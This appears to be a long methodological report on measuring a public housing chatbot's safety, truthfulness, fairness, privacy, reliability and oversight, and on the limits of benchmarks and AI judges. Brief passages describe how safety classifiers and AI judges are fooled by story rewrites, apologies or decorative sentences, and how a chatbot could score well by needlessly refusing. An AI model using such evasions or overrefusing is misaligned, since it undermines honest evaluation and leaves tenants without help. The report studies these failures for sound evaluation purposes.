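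The housing office can fix the denominator in advance by having its developers write a set of questions that the guidance does not settle, such as whether the council will demolish a particular block next year. They could then count how many the chatbot answers instead of declining. A chatbot that declined every question would score perfectly on this test but zero on the share of ordinary questions it answers.

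People who quote a "hallucination rate" often leave out the denominator. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Fortune (2026) found that archived copies of the announcement first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2% and, about three hours later, as 2%. The figure for the previous model fell from 12.2% to 9.4% in the same revision. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers reflected its best estimate of performance. Comparing that 2% with the later model's 59% requires knowing which questions went into each.

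A chatbot that answers from official documents also needs a metric for whether the documents back up what it says. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, a September 2026 proposal for testing generative AI inside companies, offer this one:

unsupported-statement rate = factual sentences that the permitted sources do not support ÷ all sentences in the answer

A true statement counts as a failure if it comes from outside the stored guidance, because the reader has to be able to trace it. An answer can also be fully supported but wrong, as when the chatbot takes an amount from out-of-date guidance. If the store is missing a page, the chatbot may give the right amount from its training with no support.

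Padding lowers this rate, because the formula divides by all sentences. An answer with four factual sentences, one of them unsupported, scores 25%, but adding four sentences of sympathy and good wishes lowers the score to 12.5%. The office would do better to divide by factual sentences only. Ali and colleagues also measure citation precision, the share of cited passages that the citing paragraph actually uses. A chatbot can score well on citation precision by citing very little, so they recommend also reporting citation recall, which covers the citations that should be there.

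### Fairness

The simplest way to measure fairness is to calculate the other metrics separately for each group:

failure rate for a group = failures among that group's answers ÷ that group's answers scored

Suppose 3% of the chatbot's answers in English are wrong and 9% of those in Spanish, and one tenth of users write in Spanish. If both groups ask the same number of questions per person, the overall rate is

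(0.9 × 3%) + (0.1 × 9%) = 3.6%

The overall error rate of 3.6% is close to the English rate, so a manager who saw only that number would not know that Spanish-speaking tenants get wrong answers three times as often as English-speaking ones. The overall rate can even improve while the Spanish answers get worse. If the next version has error rates of 2% in English and 12% in Spanish, the overall rate falls to 3.0%.

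Some evaluators report the gap between groups instead, which here is six percentage points. Developers could close that gap by making the English answers worse, so the office should report each group's own rate. To do that, it has to know who is in each group. It can see what language a message is in, but usually not whether the tenant has a disability. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) notes that data from generative systems often lack labels for group membership. Before launch, the developers can avoid needing these labels by writing the same question several ways, for example in Spanish, in hurried English without punctuation, and with a mention of a learning disability.

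Most established fairness measures were developed for classifiers. If a model approves or rejects loans, an evaluator can compare approval rates between groups (a measure called demographic parity) or how often the model wrongly rejects people who would have repaid. Every applicant is either approved or rejected, and everyone agrees that approval is the good outcome. A chatbot's reply has no such outcome, and it may be unclear whether the reply helped or harmed anyone.

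Evaluators have sometimes forced classifier measures onto language models anyway. In the DecodingTrust-Fair benchmark, they give a model a description of a person, with attributes such as race, gender, age and education, and ask whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. They then compare the results by race and gender. A model that has learned accurate facts about unequal pay may show larger differences and so score worse. Desai and colleagues found that the benchmark's ranking of models was more closely related to rankings on knowledge tests than to rankings on other bias tests.

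Equal treatment is also the wrong aim for many replies. A tenant who uses a wheelchair and reports a broken lift should not get the same answer as a tenant who can take the stairs. Truong and colleagues propose an alternative that builds on a principle from political philosophy called fair equality of chances. It asks evaluators to specify three things: the harm or benefit that people receive, the "morally decisive" factors that justify a difference in treatment, and the "morally arbitrary" factors that do not. A system is fair if

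F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)

for every d and every pair of groups s and s′. Here b is the benefit or harm, d is a person's position on the decisive factors, s and s′ are groups that differ only in arbitrary factors, and F is the distribution of b. In words, people whose circumstances justify the same treatment should have the same chances of a good or bad result, whichever group they belong to. The condition covers the whole distribution. If English speakers always get adequate answers and Spanish speakers get excellent and useless ones in equal number, the averages might match, but the system would still be unfair.

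For the housing office, the benefit could be a correct answer that the tenant can use. The decisive factors would include how urgent the problem is and what the guidance entitles her to, while language would be arbitrary. The office has to sort the factors separately for each kind of question, because wheelchair use is decisive when the lift breaks but arbitrary when a tenant asks about an appeal deadline. It then compares tenants whose decisive factors match. Suppose the chatbot gets 5% of benefits answers and 1% of repairs answers wrong in every language. Even a group that asked only about benefits would have a failure rate of 5%, so a different mix of questions could explain part of a gap between groups, but not a rate as high as the Spanish speakers' 9%.

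Truong and colleagues apply their scheme to three published metrics for stereotyping. One counts words that distinguish descriptions of a marginalised group from those of a dominant group. Another changes a detail in the prompt, such as "baker" to "accountant", and compares how positive the continuations are. The third scores an output's words using a list that psychologists have rated for emotions such as joy and disgust. All three treat every difference between groups as unjustified, although a story about a janitor's day might be gloomier than one about an office worker's because the hours are worse. Measures of positive tone also miss patronising praise. The three metrics use unrelated scales, so nobody can tell which of two bad results is worse if they come from different metrics.

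Truong and colleagues do not test whether evaluators who use their scheme produce better measurements. They also leave open which factors are decisive, which is what people mostly argue about. A team under pressure could call language a decisive factor and explain away the 9%. Under the scheme, the team must at least write that assumption down, so a Spanish-speaking tenant can object to it.

### Privacy, reliability and oversight

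Privacy failures are often easier to recognise than unfair ones, because a leaked phone number is a phone number whoever reads it. The usual metric is

leakage rate = conversations in which the chatbot reveals a protected detail ÷ conversations in which a tester tried to obtain one

The unit of measurement should be the conversation, since a questioner can get a tenant's street from one reply and the house number from another. The developers can add invented tenants to a test copy of any records the chatbot can access, then use a program to search the replies for those tenants' details. The program would miss indirect descriptions such as "the flat above the bakery on Mill Lane", so someone should also read a sample.

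A team can get a leakage rate of zero by testing only with ordinary questions, which are unlikely to produce a leak. The office should therefore publish the kinds of attempt along with the rate. When a red team makes the attempts, the rate is an attack success rate, which is weak evidence of how often leaks would happen in ordinary use. The office also needs to measure the share of tenants' legitimate requests for their own information that the chatbot handles correctly, because developers could otherwise protect privacy by making the chatbot refuse to discuss repairs at all.

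Reliability is not one of the office's five goals, but a truthful answer is of little use if the chatbot gives it only some of the time. The standard metric, written pass^k and read "pass hat k", is the chance that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If the developers run a question K times and c runs succeed, the estimate for that question is

C(c, k) ÷ C(K, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k items from n. They then average over all the questions. Suppose the chatbot answers a question correctly in nine runs out of ten. The chance that four runs picked from those ten are all correct is 126 ÷ 210, or 60%. If every question is like this, the chatbot has an accuracy of 90% and a pass^4 of 60%. A different chatbot that always gets nine questions right and always gets the tenth wrong also has an accuracy of 90%, but its pass^4 is 90%.

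The two chatbots need different fixes. Developers can find the tenth question and correct the answer, but the chatbot that errs at random may give any tenant a wrong answer on any day. Ali and colleagues cite earlier research in which AI agents succeeded on 60% of single attempts but succeeded on all eight attempts only 25% of the time. If every attempt at every task had had an independent 60% chance of success, the second figure would have been 0.6⁸, or 1.7%, so the agents must have been reliable on some tasks and very unreliable on others.

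Developers can also make a chatbot look reliable by repeating a question in identical wording with the randomness turned down. Tenants will phrase the same question differently, and small changes in phrasing can change a language model's answer, so at least some of the repeated runs should vary the wording.

Organisations rarely measure oversight at all. They state that a person is "in the loop" and assume that the person will notice mistakes. Ali and colleagues treat human review as a component with its own failure rate, and propose two metrics:

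reviewer catch rate = planted errors that reviewers find ÷ errors planted

false acceptance rate = faulty outputs that reviewers accept ÷ faulty outputs they see

Suppose the office hides 50 errors in 40 of the transcripts its staff review. The staff find 35 of the errors, a catch rate of 70%, and approve 12 of the 40 faulty transcripts, a false acceptance rate of 30%. The two rates add up to 100% here only by coincidence, because the first counts errors and the second counts whole transcripts. A reviewer who spots a spelling mistake but overlooks the wrong deadline beside it has caught half the errors and may still approve the transcript.

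Reviewers who reject everything score perfectly on both metrics, so the office also needs to measure the share of sound answers they reject and the minutes they spend on each answer. The planted errors should resemble the chatbot's real ones. Staff will immediately notice a weekly benefit of £8,460, but they may miss a two-month deadline when the guidance gives one month.

Where a person checks every output before anyone uses it, the catch rate gives an estimate of what gets through:

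errors that remain ≈ error rate before review × (1 − catch rate)

Ali and colleagues suspect that reviewers of fluent, well-cited drafts catch less than 70% of errors, and that this share falls as the drafts improve. If so, better models may bring less benefit than expected. Suppose a new model halves the rate of unsupported statements from 3.2% to 1.6%, but reviewers relax and their catch rate drops from 70% to 40%. The rate of unsupported statements after review is then 0.96% with either model. This is only a hypothesis. The paper reports a trial at a global bank, but the bank did not measure either oversight metric.

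The housing office is in a weaker position than the bank to catch errors, because tenants read the chatbot's answers before staff do. If staff later review 5% of conversations and catch 70% of the errors in them, they find 3.5% of all errors. That is enough to notice a recurring fault but not to protect individual tenants, who depend on the button that transfers them to a person. The office should therefore also measure how often someone replies promptly after a tenant presses that button.

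### Ready-made benchmarks or purpose-built tests

The office could take some of these metrics from published benchmarks. AILuminate, which the industry consortium MLCommons first released in December 2024, is a prominent one for safety. It tests chat models with prompts from twelve hazard categories and grades each model on a five-point scale. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them.

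Shared tests like this let the office compare suppliers, because they all face the same prompts and the same scorer. The office learns very little if three suppliers each report results from a test of their own design. A small public body also should not write thousands of prompts about weapons or suicide when specialists have already done so. Outsiders can also check a public test. Desai and colleagues had to leave out benchmarks whose data were not available, so their study could not show whether a company's private test was any good.

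Checks on public benchmarks have been discouraging. The largest is a review by Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford and colleagues. It is also called *Measuring What Matters* but is unrelated to the study of 791 responsible AI measures with the same main title. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and an AI model screened out papers that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those and kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark for language models. They recorded how each paper defined what it measured, chose its tasks, scored the results and justified its claims.

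| What the reviewers looked for | Share of the 445 benchmark papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what it measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compares its results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

Of the definitions the papers did give, 47.8% were contested, and the reviewers mention "harmlessness" as a typical example. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. These figures describe what the papers documented, and a benchmark with no written defence may still be sound. The reviewers also had to use judgement, and they agreed only moderately on a sample of 46 papers that they coded twice (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review leaves out benchmarks that companies and consortia published outside the conferences, including AILuminate.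 Most of the benchmarks it covers test capabilities such as reasoning or coding rather than responsible AI goals.

Desai and colleagues have more direct results on safety and fairness. Two benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models in roughly the same order. Tests of reasoning or knowledge mostly did, but tests of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often did not, and some pairs ranked models in nearly unrelated or even opposite orders. The researchers point out that safety might have many parts, so two sound tests could disagree. Even so, a buyer who sees "bias: 92%" does not know which part the score covers.

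BBQ, a widely quoted bias benchmark, may hardly measure bias. A typical item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question cannot be answered. A model might pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. When 53 models were ranked by BBQ accuracy, their rankings matched those on reasoning tests more closely than those on other bias tests. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark for which companies report results when they release a commercial model.

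The scoring method also affected the rankings. Benchmarks scored by an AI model tended to rank models similarly even when they were meant to measure different concepts, which suggests that part of each score reflects the scoring model's biases.

A public test's questions may also have been in a model's training data. Bean and colleagues mention a well-known set of school maths problems on which models did significantly worse when researchers wrote new questions of the same kind. Some public benchmarks remain usable, though. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its factual questions private, and in October 2026 the results of 86 models on the public and private questions were almost identical (a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points).

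Practitioners have noticed these problems. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems built on language models, six of them at large technology companies. Representational harms occur when a system demeans or stereotypes a social group or fails to acknowledge that the group exists. Researchers have published dozens of tests for these harms, but no more than two of the 12 interviewees used any one test, and five could not use any public test. In *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier short paper on what appear to be the same interviews, 11 of the 12 doubted that public tests measured what they were supposed to, and 11 found them too general for their own systems.

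One interviewee examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate speech detectors and found that many samples merely contained gendered words. Another built tests of workplace situations because the public ones covered only casual chat. Half of the interviewees were uncomfortable using public benchmarks because the models might have trained on them. Licensing rules, customer confidentiality or a lack of time to search could also make it hard to use a test, even one that people liked. One interviewee said "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem.

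Harvey and colleagues warn against treating their interviewees as typical. They emailed 73 practitioners they did not know and got one interview that way, and people with grievances about public tests were probably more willing to talk. The interviews can therefore help identify problems, but they can't be used to estimate how common those problems are.

The interviewees seldom checked whether their home-made tests gave the same result twice, and some didn't measure a harm if they had no idea how to fix it. One said that colleagues preferred a short list of cases that must never fail, perhaps 30, to a large benchmark. The housing office might well keep such a list and run it after every change. It would catch a fault that had come back, but 30 hand-picked cases give almost no information about how often the chatbot is wrong.

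Ali and colleagues make the fullest case for tailored tests. Benchmark designers want a test that works for every organisation, so they leave out the documents, rules and reviewers that determine whether a system works in any one of them. At the bank, experts graded two models' drafts of credit memos against the bank's own policy. Gemini 2.5 made fewer unsupported statements than Llama 4 (1.6% of sentences against 3.2%), but its check for compliance with policy found fewer of the mandatory items (80% against 95%). Llama scored higher overall when the researchers weighted six metrics equally, and Gemini scored higher when they gave more weight to unsupported statements and citations. The bank could not have learned from a public benchmark which metrics mattered more to it, and a single combined score would have hidden the choice.

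The bank's trial also shows that a tailored test can be carelessly designed or run. The bank did not record sample sizes, margins of error or how closely the graders agreed, and graders sometimes knew which system had produced a draft. For one metric, the standard for full release was accidentally looser than the minimum standard. The original design for another part of the trial had the model grade its own hallucinations. The researchers disclose these flaws, but a supplier with a private test might not. Their paper also does not compare the decisions that organisations reach using tailored tests with those they reach using standard ones.

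The housing office can use AILuminate and similar benchmarks to narrow down the suppliers, since a model that does badly on general hazards is a poor starting point. To decide whether to release the system, the office needs its own test questions, which cover its own rules and use its tenants' words. It could still borrow parts of published tests. Harvey and colleagues ask researchers to publish tests that others can take apart and adapt, but say that anyone who adapts one has to check its validity again.

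### The chatbot's metric sheet

The office can now record its choices on a one-page sheet. *Dimensions of Generative AI Evaluation Design* (Dow, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues) lists seven things to decide for every evaluation: the setting, the type of task, the source of the inputs, the style of interaction, the duration, the type of metric and the scoring method. The sheet covers most of these in its columns for metric, population and scorer. The scorers it lists are provisional, and the office still has to measure their errors. The threshold column stays empty until the office decides how much failure it can accept, which it should do before it sees any results.

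| Goal | Concept | Metric | Population | Scorer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Harmful advice | Harmful answers ÷ answers scored | Ordinary questions in the expected mix of benefits and repairs | Benefits adviser or repairs officer | |
| Safety | Needless refusal | Harmless requests refused ÷ harmless requests made | Harmless requests that mention violence, gas, poison or similar | Housing officer | |
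| Truthfulness | Materially wrong advice | Answers with any of the four errors ÷ answers scored, with possible losses marked | Ordinary questions in the expected mix | Benefits adviser or repairs officer, using that day's guidance | |
| Truthfulness | Unsupported statements | Factual sentences without support in the guidance ÷ factual sentences | The same answers | AI model, with an adviser checking a sample | |
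| Truthfulness | Guessing | Unanswerable questions answered anyway ÷ unanswerable questions asked | Questions that the guidance does not settle | Benefits adviser | |
| Fairness | Unequal service | Rates of wrong advice and needless refusal for each group, by type of question | Matched questions in several languages and writing styles, with and without a stated disability | Bilingual advisers, with tenants judging clarity | |
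| Privacy | Disclosure of personal details | Conversations with a leak ÷ conversations in which a tester sought one | Attempts to obtain details of invented tenants | Program for exact matches, a person for the rest | |
| Privacy | Access to one's own details | Legitimate requests handled correctly ÷ legitimate requests made | Invented tenants asking about their own repairs | Housing officer | |
| Reliability | Repeated correctness | pass^4, from ten runs of each question | Ordinary questions, each in several wordings | Benefits adviser or repairs officer | |
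| Oversight | Detection of errors | Planted errors found ÷ errors planted | Transcripts that staff review | Analyst with the list of planted errors | |
| Oversight | Wrong approval and wrong rejection | Faulty answers approved ÷ faulty answers; sound answers rejected ÷ sound answers | The same transcripts | The same analyst | |
| Oversight | Access to a person | Requests for staff answered within an hour ÷ requests for staff | Trial requests at all hours of the week | Program, from the time records | |

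## People and AI models as scorers

The housing office's metric sheet lists a scorer for every metric, but nobody has checked how often those scorers are right. If a benefits adviser overlooks one wrong deadline in three, the office will report an error rate that is a third too low, however well it has defined a wrong deadline. If a stricter colleague takes over, the chatbot will appear to have got worse.

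Scorers differ in cost, consistency and the mistakes they make. The office could look for missing referrals with a keyword rule that flags any answer about a water leak that omits the emergency number. The rule costs almost nothing to run, but it would pass an answer that gives the number and then advises the tenant to wait until morning. An adviser would normally catch that answer, but might miss it after reading about 200 answers that day.

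| Scorer | Cost | Consistency | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, such as a benefits adviser | High: minutes of skilled time per answer | Fair; experts tire, and differ on borderline cases | Fills gaps in an unclear answer from her own knowledge |
| Affected user, such as a tenant | Moderate: the office must find and pay people | Varies with the person's circumstances | Accepts a confident but wrong statement of the rules |
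| Crowd worker | Low | Varies between workers and with the guidelines | Rushes; misses specialist or local meanings |
| Keyword rule | Almost nothing | Perfect | Misses rewordings; flags harmless uses of a word |
| Trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples | High at first for the labels, then very low | Usually near perfect on identical text | Misses failures unlike its examples; reacts to style |
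| AI judge, a language model that scores answers by written instructions | Low | Good on identical text, but not perfect | Reacts to style and order; may favour its own answers |

### Correcting for an imperfect scorer

A scorer can let a failure through or flag an answer that has nothing wrong with it. Two quantities describe how well it avoids these mistakes:

sensitivity = real failures that the scorer flags ÷ all real failures

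specificity = faultless answers that the scorer passes ÷ all faultless answers

A "real" failure here is one that careful experts would call a failure under the office's definition. (Some papers treat correct answers as the thing to detect, in which case the two terms change places.)

Suppose the office uses an AI judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.98. If the chatbot gave 3,000 faultless answers, the judge would wrongly flag 60 of them, so the measured failure rate would be 2% instead of zero.

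The office can correct for this. The answers that the judge flags are the real failures it catches plus its false alarms, so

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

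Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges and adds a confidence interval.

If the judge flags 4% of the chatbot's answers, the estimate is (0.04 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.78, or about 2.6%. In a test of 3,000 answers, that means 120 flags and about 77 real failures. The judge has caught about 62 of those failures and missed 15, and the other 58 flags are false alarms. The formula improves the estimated rate but doesn't show the office which flags are false alarms.

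Estimating an AI judge's sensitivity and specificity requires people to score a sample of the same answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers, did this for an AI judge that looked for similar pairs of comments. The judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs (a sensitivity of 0.871) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (a specificity of 0.968). The researchers then used those figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs.

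When failures are rare, the corrected failure rate depends far more on the judge's specificity than on its sensitivity, because nearly all the answers are faultless. If the judge's specificity is really 0.97, the corrected rate falls from 2.6% to 1.3%. If its sensitivity is really 0.70, the rate rises only to 2.9%. Even if experts had labelled 750 faultless answers, sampling error would leave the specificity uncertain by about a percentage point either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 1.3% to 3.8%. The office would get about as good an estimate by ignoring the judge and using the failure rate among the answers its experts had labelled. Lee and colleagues work out when adding an AI judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, which depends on the true failure rate and the judge's two error rates.

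### When the correction fails

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity called Youden's J. A judge that flags 80% of failures and also 80% of faultless answers has a J of zero, so its flags carry no information. When J is small, the division magnifies every error in the other figures. The formula can also produce a negative rate. If the office's judge flagged only 1% of answers, the estimate would be −1.3%, probably because the office had underestimated the judge's specificity.

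A judge that flags nothing is even worse. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that checked AI agents handling live transactions. It recognised only about a fifth of the kinds of failure that occurred, and it reported a failure rate of 0% in the main batch. No correction could recover the true rate from that 0% without human labels.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every system. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption on exam answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On maths, one judge had a J of 0.64 for Gemma's answers and 0.67 for Qwen's, but on biology its J was 0.18 for Gemma's and 0.53 for Qwen's. In one biology comparison, using the same error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In some of Fiedler's simulations, correcting a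 comparison this way made it less accurate.

The same thing can happen between groups of users. The chatbot in the earlier example gets 3% of English answers and 9% of Spanish answers wrong. If the judge's sensitivity is 0.80 in English but only 0.40 in Spanish, it will flag 4.3% of the English answers and 5.4% of the Spanish ones. If the office corrects both figures with the judge's English error rates, it gets 3.0% and 4.4%, so it reports a gap of 1.4 percentage points instead of six. The office can prevent this only by having people label enough answers in each language.

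Fiedler got better results from a method that starts with the failure rate in the human-labelled sample and uses the judge's verdicts only to refine it. It needs human labels for each system, and Lee and colleagues warn that such methods become biased when the labelled answers are of a different kind from the rest.

### When raters disagree

All of this takes the experts' labels as the truth, but experts disagree too. Suppose two advisers each score the same 1,000 answers, each marks 30 as failures, and only 12 of those are the same answers. They agree on 964 answers, or 96.4%. That sounds excellent, but they would agree on 94.2% by chance (0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03), because both of them pass nearly everything. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

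κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is 0.38, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha applies a similar idea to any number of raters, and the intraclass correlation does so for numerical scores. Evaluators should also report the plain percentage, since either figure alone can mislead. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), an AI judge and two experts decided whether an AI counsellor's replies were harmful. They agreed on 78% to 87% of replies, which the paper calls strong alignment, but κ was only 0.33 to 0.39, conventionally rated "fair".

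Low agreement between scorers can come from carelessness or from real differences of view, which need different remedies. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies about mental health, and their intraclass correlations ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. The paper attributes this to principled disagreement about what a good reply is. That is plausible, but each psychiatrist scored each reply only once, so the study could not measure how consistent each psychiatrist's own scores were.

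The housing office can measure an adviser's consistency by mixing 50 answers she has already scored back into her pile after two weeks. If she changes her own verdicts, she needs clearer guidelines or shorter shifts. If two advisers keep to opposite verdicts and can both explain why, the definition doesn't settle the case, and the people who wrote it should decide. A majority vote would produce a single label either way, so the office couldn't tell which problem it had.

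A single rater can also find two different verdicts on the same item defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects checks on AI judges. The usual check forces people and AI judges to pick one rating per item, then counts how often they match. Suppose that an adviser and an AI judge would both rate the answer "you have 28 days to appeal" as reasonably either a pass or a failure. If the adviser habitually passes such cases and the judge fails them, the check counts a disagreement even though they assess the answer in the same way. Another AI judge might match the adviser's verdicts for reasons she would reject.

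Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models as judges on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They asked the judges both for a single rating and for every rating that could reasonably apply. Judges chosen using single ratings performed as much as 31% worse in use than those chosen using the fuller ratings. That worst-case figure depends partly on assumptions, because the existing datasets held only single ratings from people. The researchers had to model which other ratings those people would have accepted, and they tried a range of possibilities.

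Their main advice is to tell raters what to do when more than one rating is reasonable, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that is impossible, evaluators should let raters select every rating they could defend. In their experiments, collecting both kinds of rating for 100 items recovered most of the benefit. If the housing office's advisers marked 15 answers in 1,000 as failures and another 20 as "could be either", the office could report a failure rate between 1.5% and 3.5%. It could then set a policy that doubtful deadlines count as failures, instead of leaving the decision to each adviser.

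### Evidence on AI judges

AI judges tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that US doctors had asked about patient care. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, shown in random order without the models' names. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven ranked that same answer, and all eight models favoured themselves. Better writing cannot explain the gap, because the rankings compared are of the same answer. But the baseline is the other models' rankings, so the result does not show which ranking a doctor would agree with. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large.

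AI judges may favor their own output more when ranking answers than when applying yes-or-no criteria. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested objective criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas. When an answer failed a criterion, some judges were over 50% more likely to pass it if it was their own than if it came from an unrelated model. But on those instruction-following tests, the bias was statistically significant for only two of 12 judges, and it was weaker than in head-to-head comparisons. On a set of medical conversations with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A majority vote of five judges from different model families reduced the bias but did not remove it.

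There is also evidence that a good rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, can be enough to prevent a model from favoring its own answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, and longer answers gained no advantage. The study covered only two models, so others may still show this bias. The housing office can avoid most of the risk by choosing a judge from a different family than its chatbot's model. When it compares several suppliers, it may need a panel of judges.

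Judges also react to wording that has nothing to do with safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, gave 11 judges pairs of harmful answers that were identical except that one began with an apology for being unable to respond. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo nearly always called the apologetic version safer. When the judges compared answers from two different models, adding apologies to one model's answers shifted its win rate by up to 15 percentage points, and changing the order of the answers shifted it by up to 29. When they repeated the same comparisons, most judges changed few of their verdicts, but three changed between 3% and 6%.

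The judges in that study are old models, but newer ones have similar weaknesses. *Style Over Substance* (2026) reports that adding one decorative sentence flipped 8% to 20% of some judges' safety verdicts, and recommends publishing the share of flipped verdicts beside the safety score. Trained classifiers are vulnerable too. In *Know Thy Judge* (2025), rewriting harmful replies as stories raised the miss rates of three widely used safety classifiers by 12 to 24 percentage points.

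The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant lengthened answers without changing their meaning, and win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges gave high scores even to long answers that belonged to unrelated questions.

Comparing a judge's verdicts with people's may not reveal such habits. If most of the safe answers in the human-labelled sample contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with the experts. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that judges that agreed more with people were not reliably harder to fool. The office should therefore also rewrite some answers in a different style, without changing their content, and see whether the verdicts change.

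On safety questions, some AI judges agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to score 32,555 simulated conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots against 22 safety criteria. Ten clinicians checked the judge by scoring 30 of the conversations, with three clinicians scoring each one. Where at least two clinicians agreed, the judge matched them 91% of the time, with an alpha of 0.63, compared with 0.55 among the clinicians themselves.

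Most of those matches concerned whether a criterion applied to a conversation. The judge and the clinicians' majority both rated the chatbot's handling in only 58 cases, fewer than three per criterion on average. That is too few to tell whether the judge is good at, for example, recognising indirect signs of suicide risk. The judge was also one of the 18 chatbots under test, although it did not rank itself first.

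In an earlier project, an AI judge rated a chatbot more favourably than clinicians did. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test of how chatbots respond to people at risk of suicide and compares its AI judge with 15 clinicians. The judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice", 88% of the time, against 46% for the clinicians. The clinicians rated 7% of the chatbot's behaviour as actively damaging, a rating the judge never used. In a later validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), agreement was 0.76 when the raters included the AI judge and about 0.77 among clinicians alone.

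Requiring an AI judge to agree with experts as well as they agree with one another is a weak test if the experts seldom agree. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026), 27 clinicians made 488 ratings of how concerning a chatbot's replies were. Their ratings correlated at 0.49 with an AI judge's, but only at 0.41 with one another's. The judge's ratings may have been close to the average clinician's, but a chatbot that satisfies the average clinician could still worry many clinicians.

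### When automated scoring is worth using

The main argument for AI judges is scale. Three clinicians spending ten minutes each on every SAFE-Teen conversation would have needed about 16,000 hours. An office that can afford human scoring only once will test its chatbot before launch but not after each change to the guidance. An AI judge can also apply the same instructions next month, as long as the office keeps using the same version of the model. It also spares people from reading thousands of messages about abuse or self-harm, which can be distressing.

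These advantages are worth having only if the office knows what mistakes the judge makes. It should write the definition first, so that the definition does not drift towards what is easy to score automatically. People should then check the judge's scores by labelling a sample that the developers did not use to improve its instructions, with enough answers from every group and system the office wants to compare. They should repeat the check whenever the chatbot, the judge or the instructions change. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using automated evaluation as a baseline or a screening tool, with periodic human review.

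For the housing office, screening is the better use of the judge. At three minutes an answer, advisers would need 150 hours to score all 3,000 test answers. Instead, they could read the 120 that the judge flagged and a random 500 of the 2,880 that it passed, which would take 31 hours. Suppose they confirm 62 of the flagged answers as failures and find three more among the 500. At that rate, the 2,880 would contain about 17 failures, so the estimated total is 79 in 3,000, or 2.6%. This estimate does not depend on knowing the judge's sensitivity or specificity, and its margin of error is roughly half what the advisers would get by reading 620 answers picked at random. They would also have 65 confirmed failures to show the developers.

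## Setting the pass criterion before the results are in

Reliable scores tell the housing office how often its chatbot fails, but not how often is too often. For that the office needs thresholds, and it should set them before the test, while nobody knows which number would let the chatbot through. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends this order. Choosing the threshold first makes people think about what they would accept, and it stops them from moving the goalposts once they have seen the results. (The EU AI Act will make advance thresholds a legal duty for high-risk systems.)

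Percentages can make a large number of failures look small, so whoever approves a threshold should see how many tenants it could affect. With 200,000 conversations a month and one question per conversation, a 0.1% limit would allow 200 failures a month, and the 0.5% limit in the earlier example would allow 1,000.

### Where the number comes from

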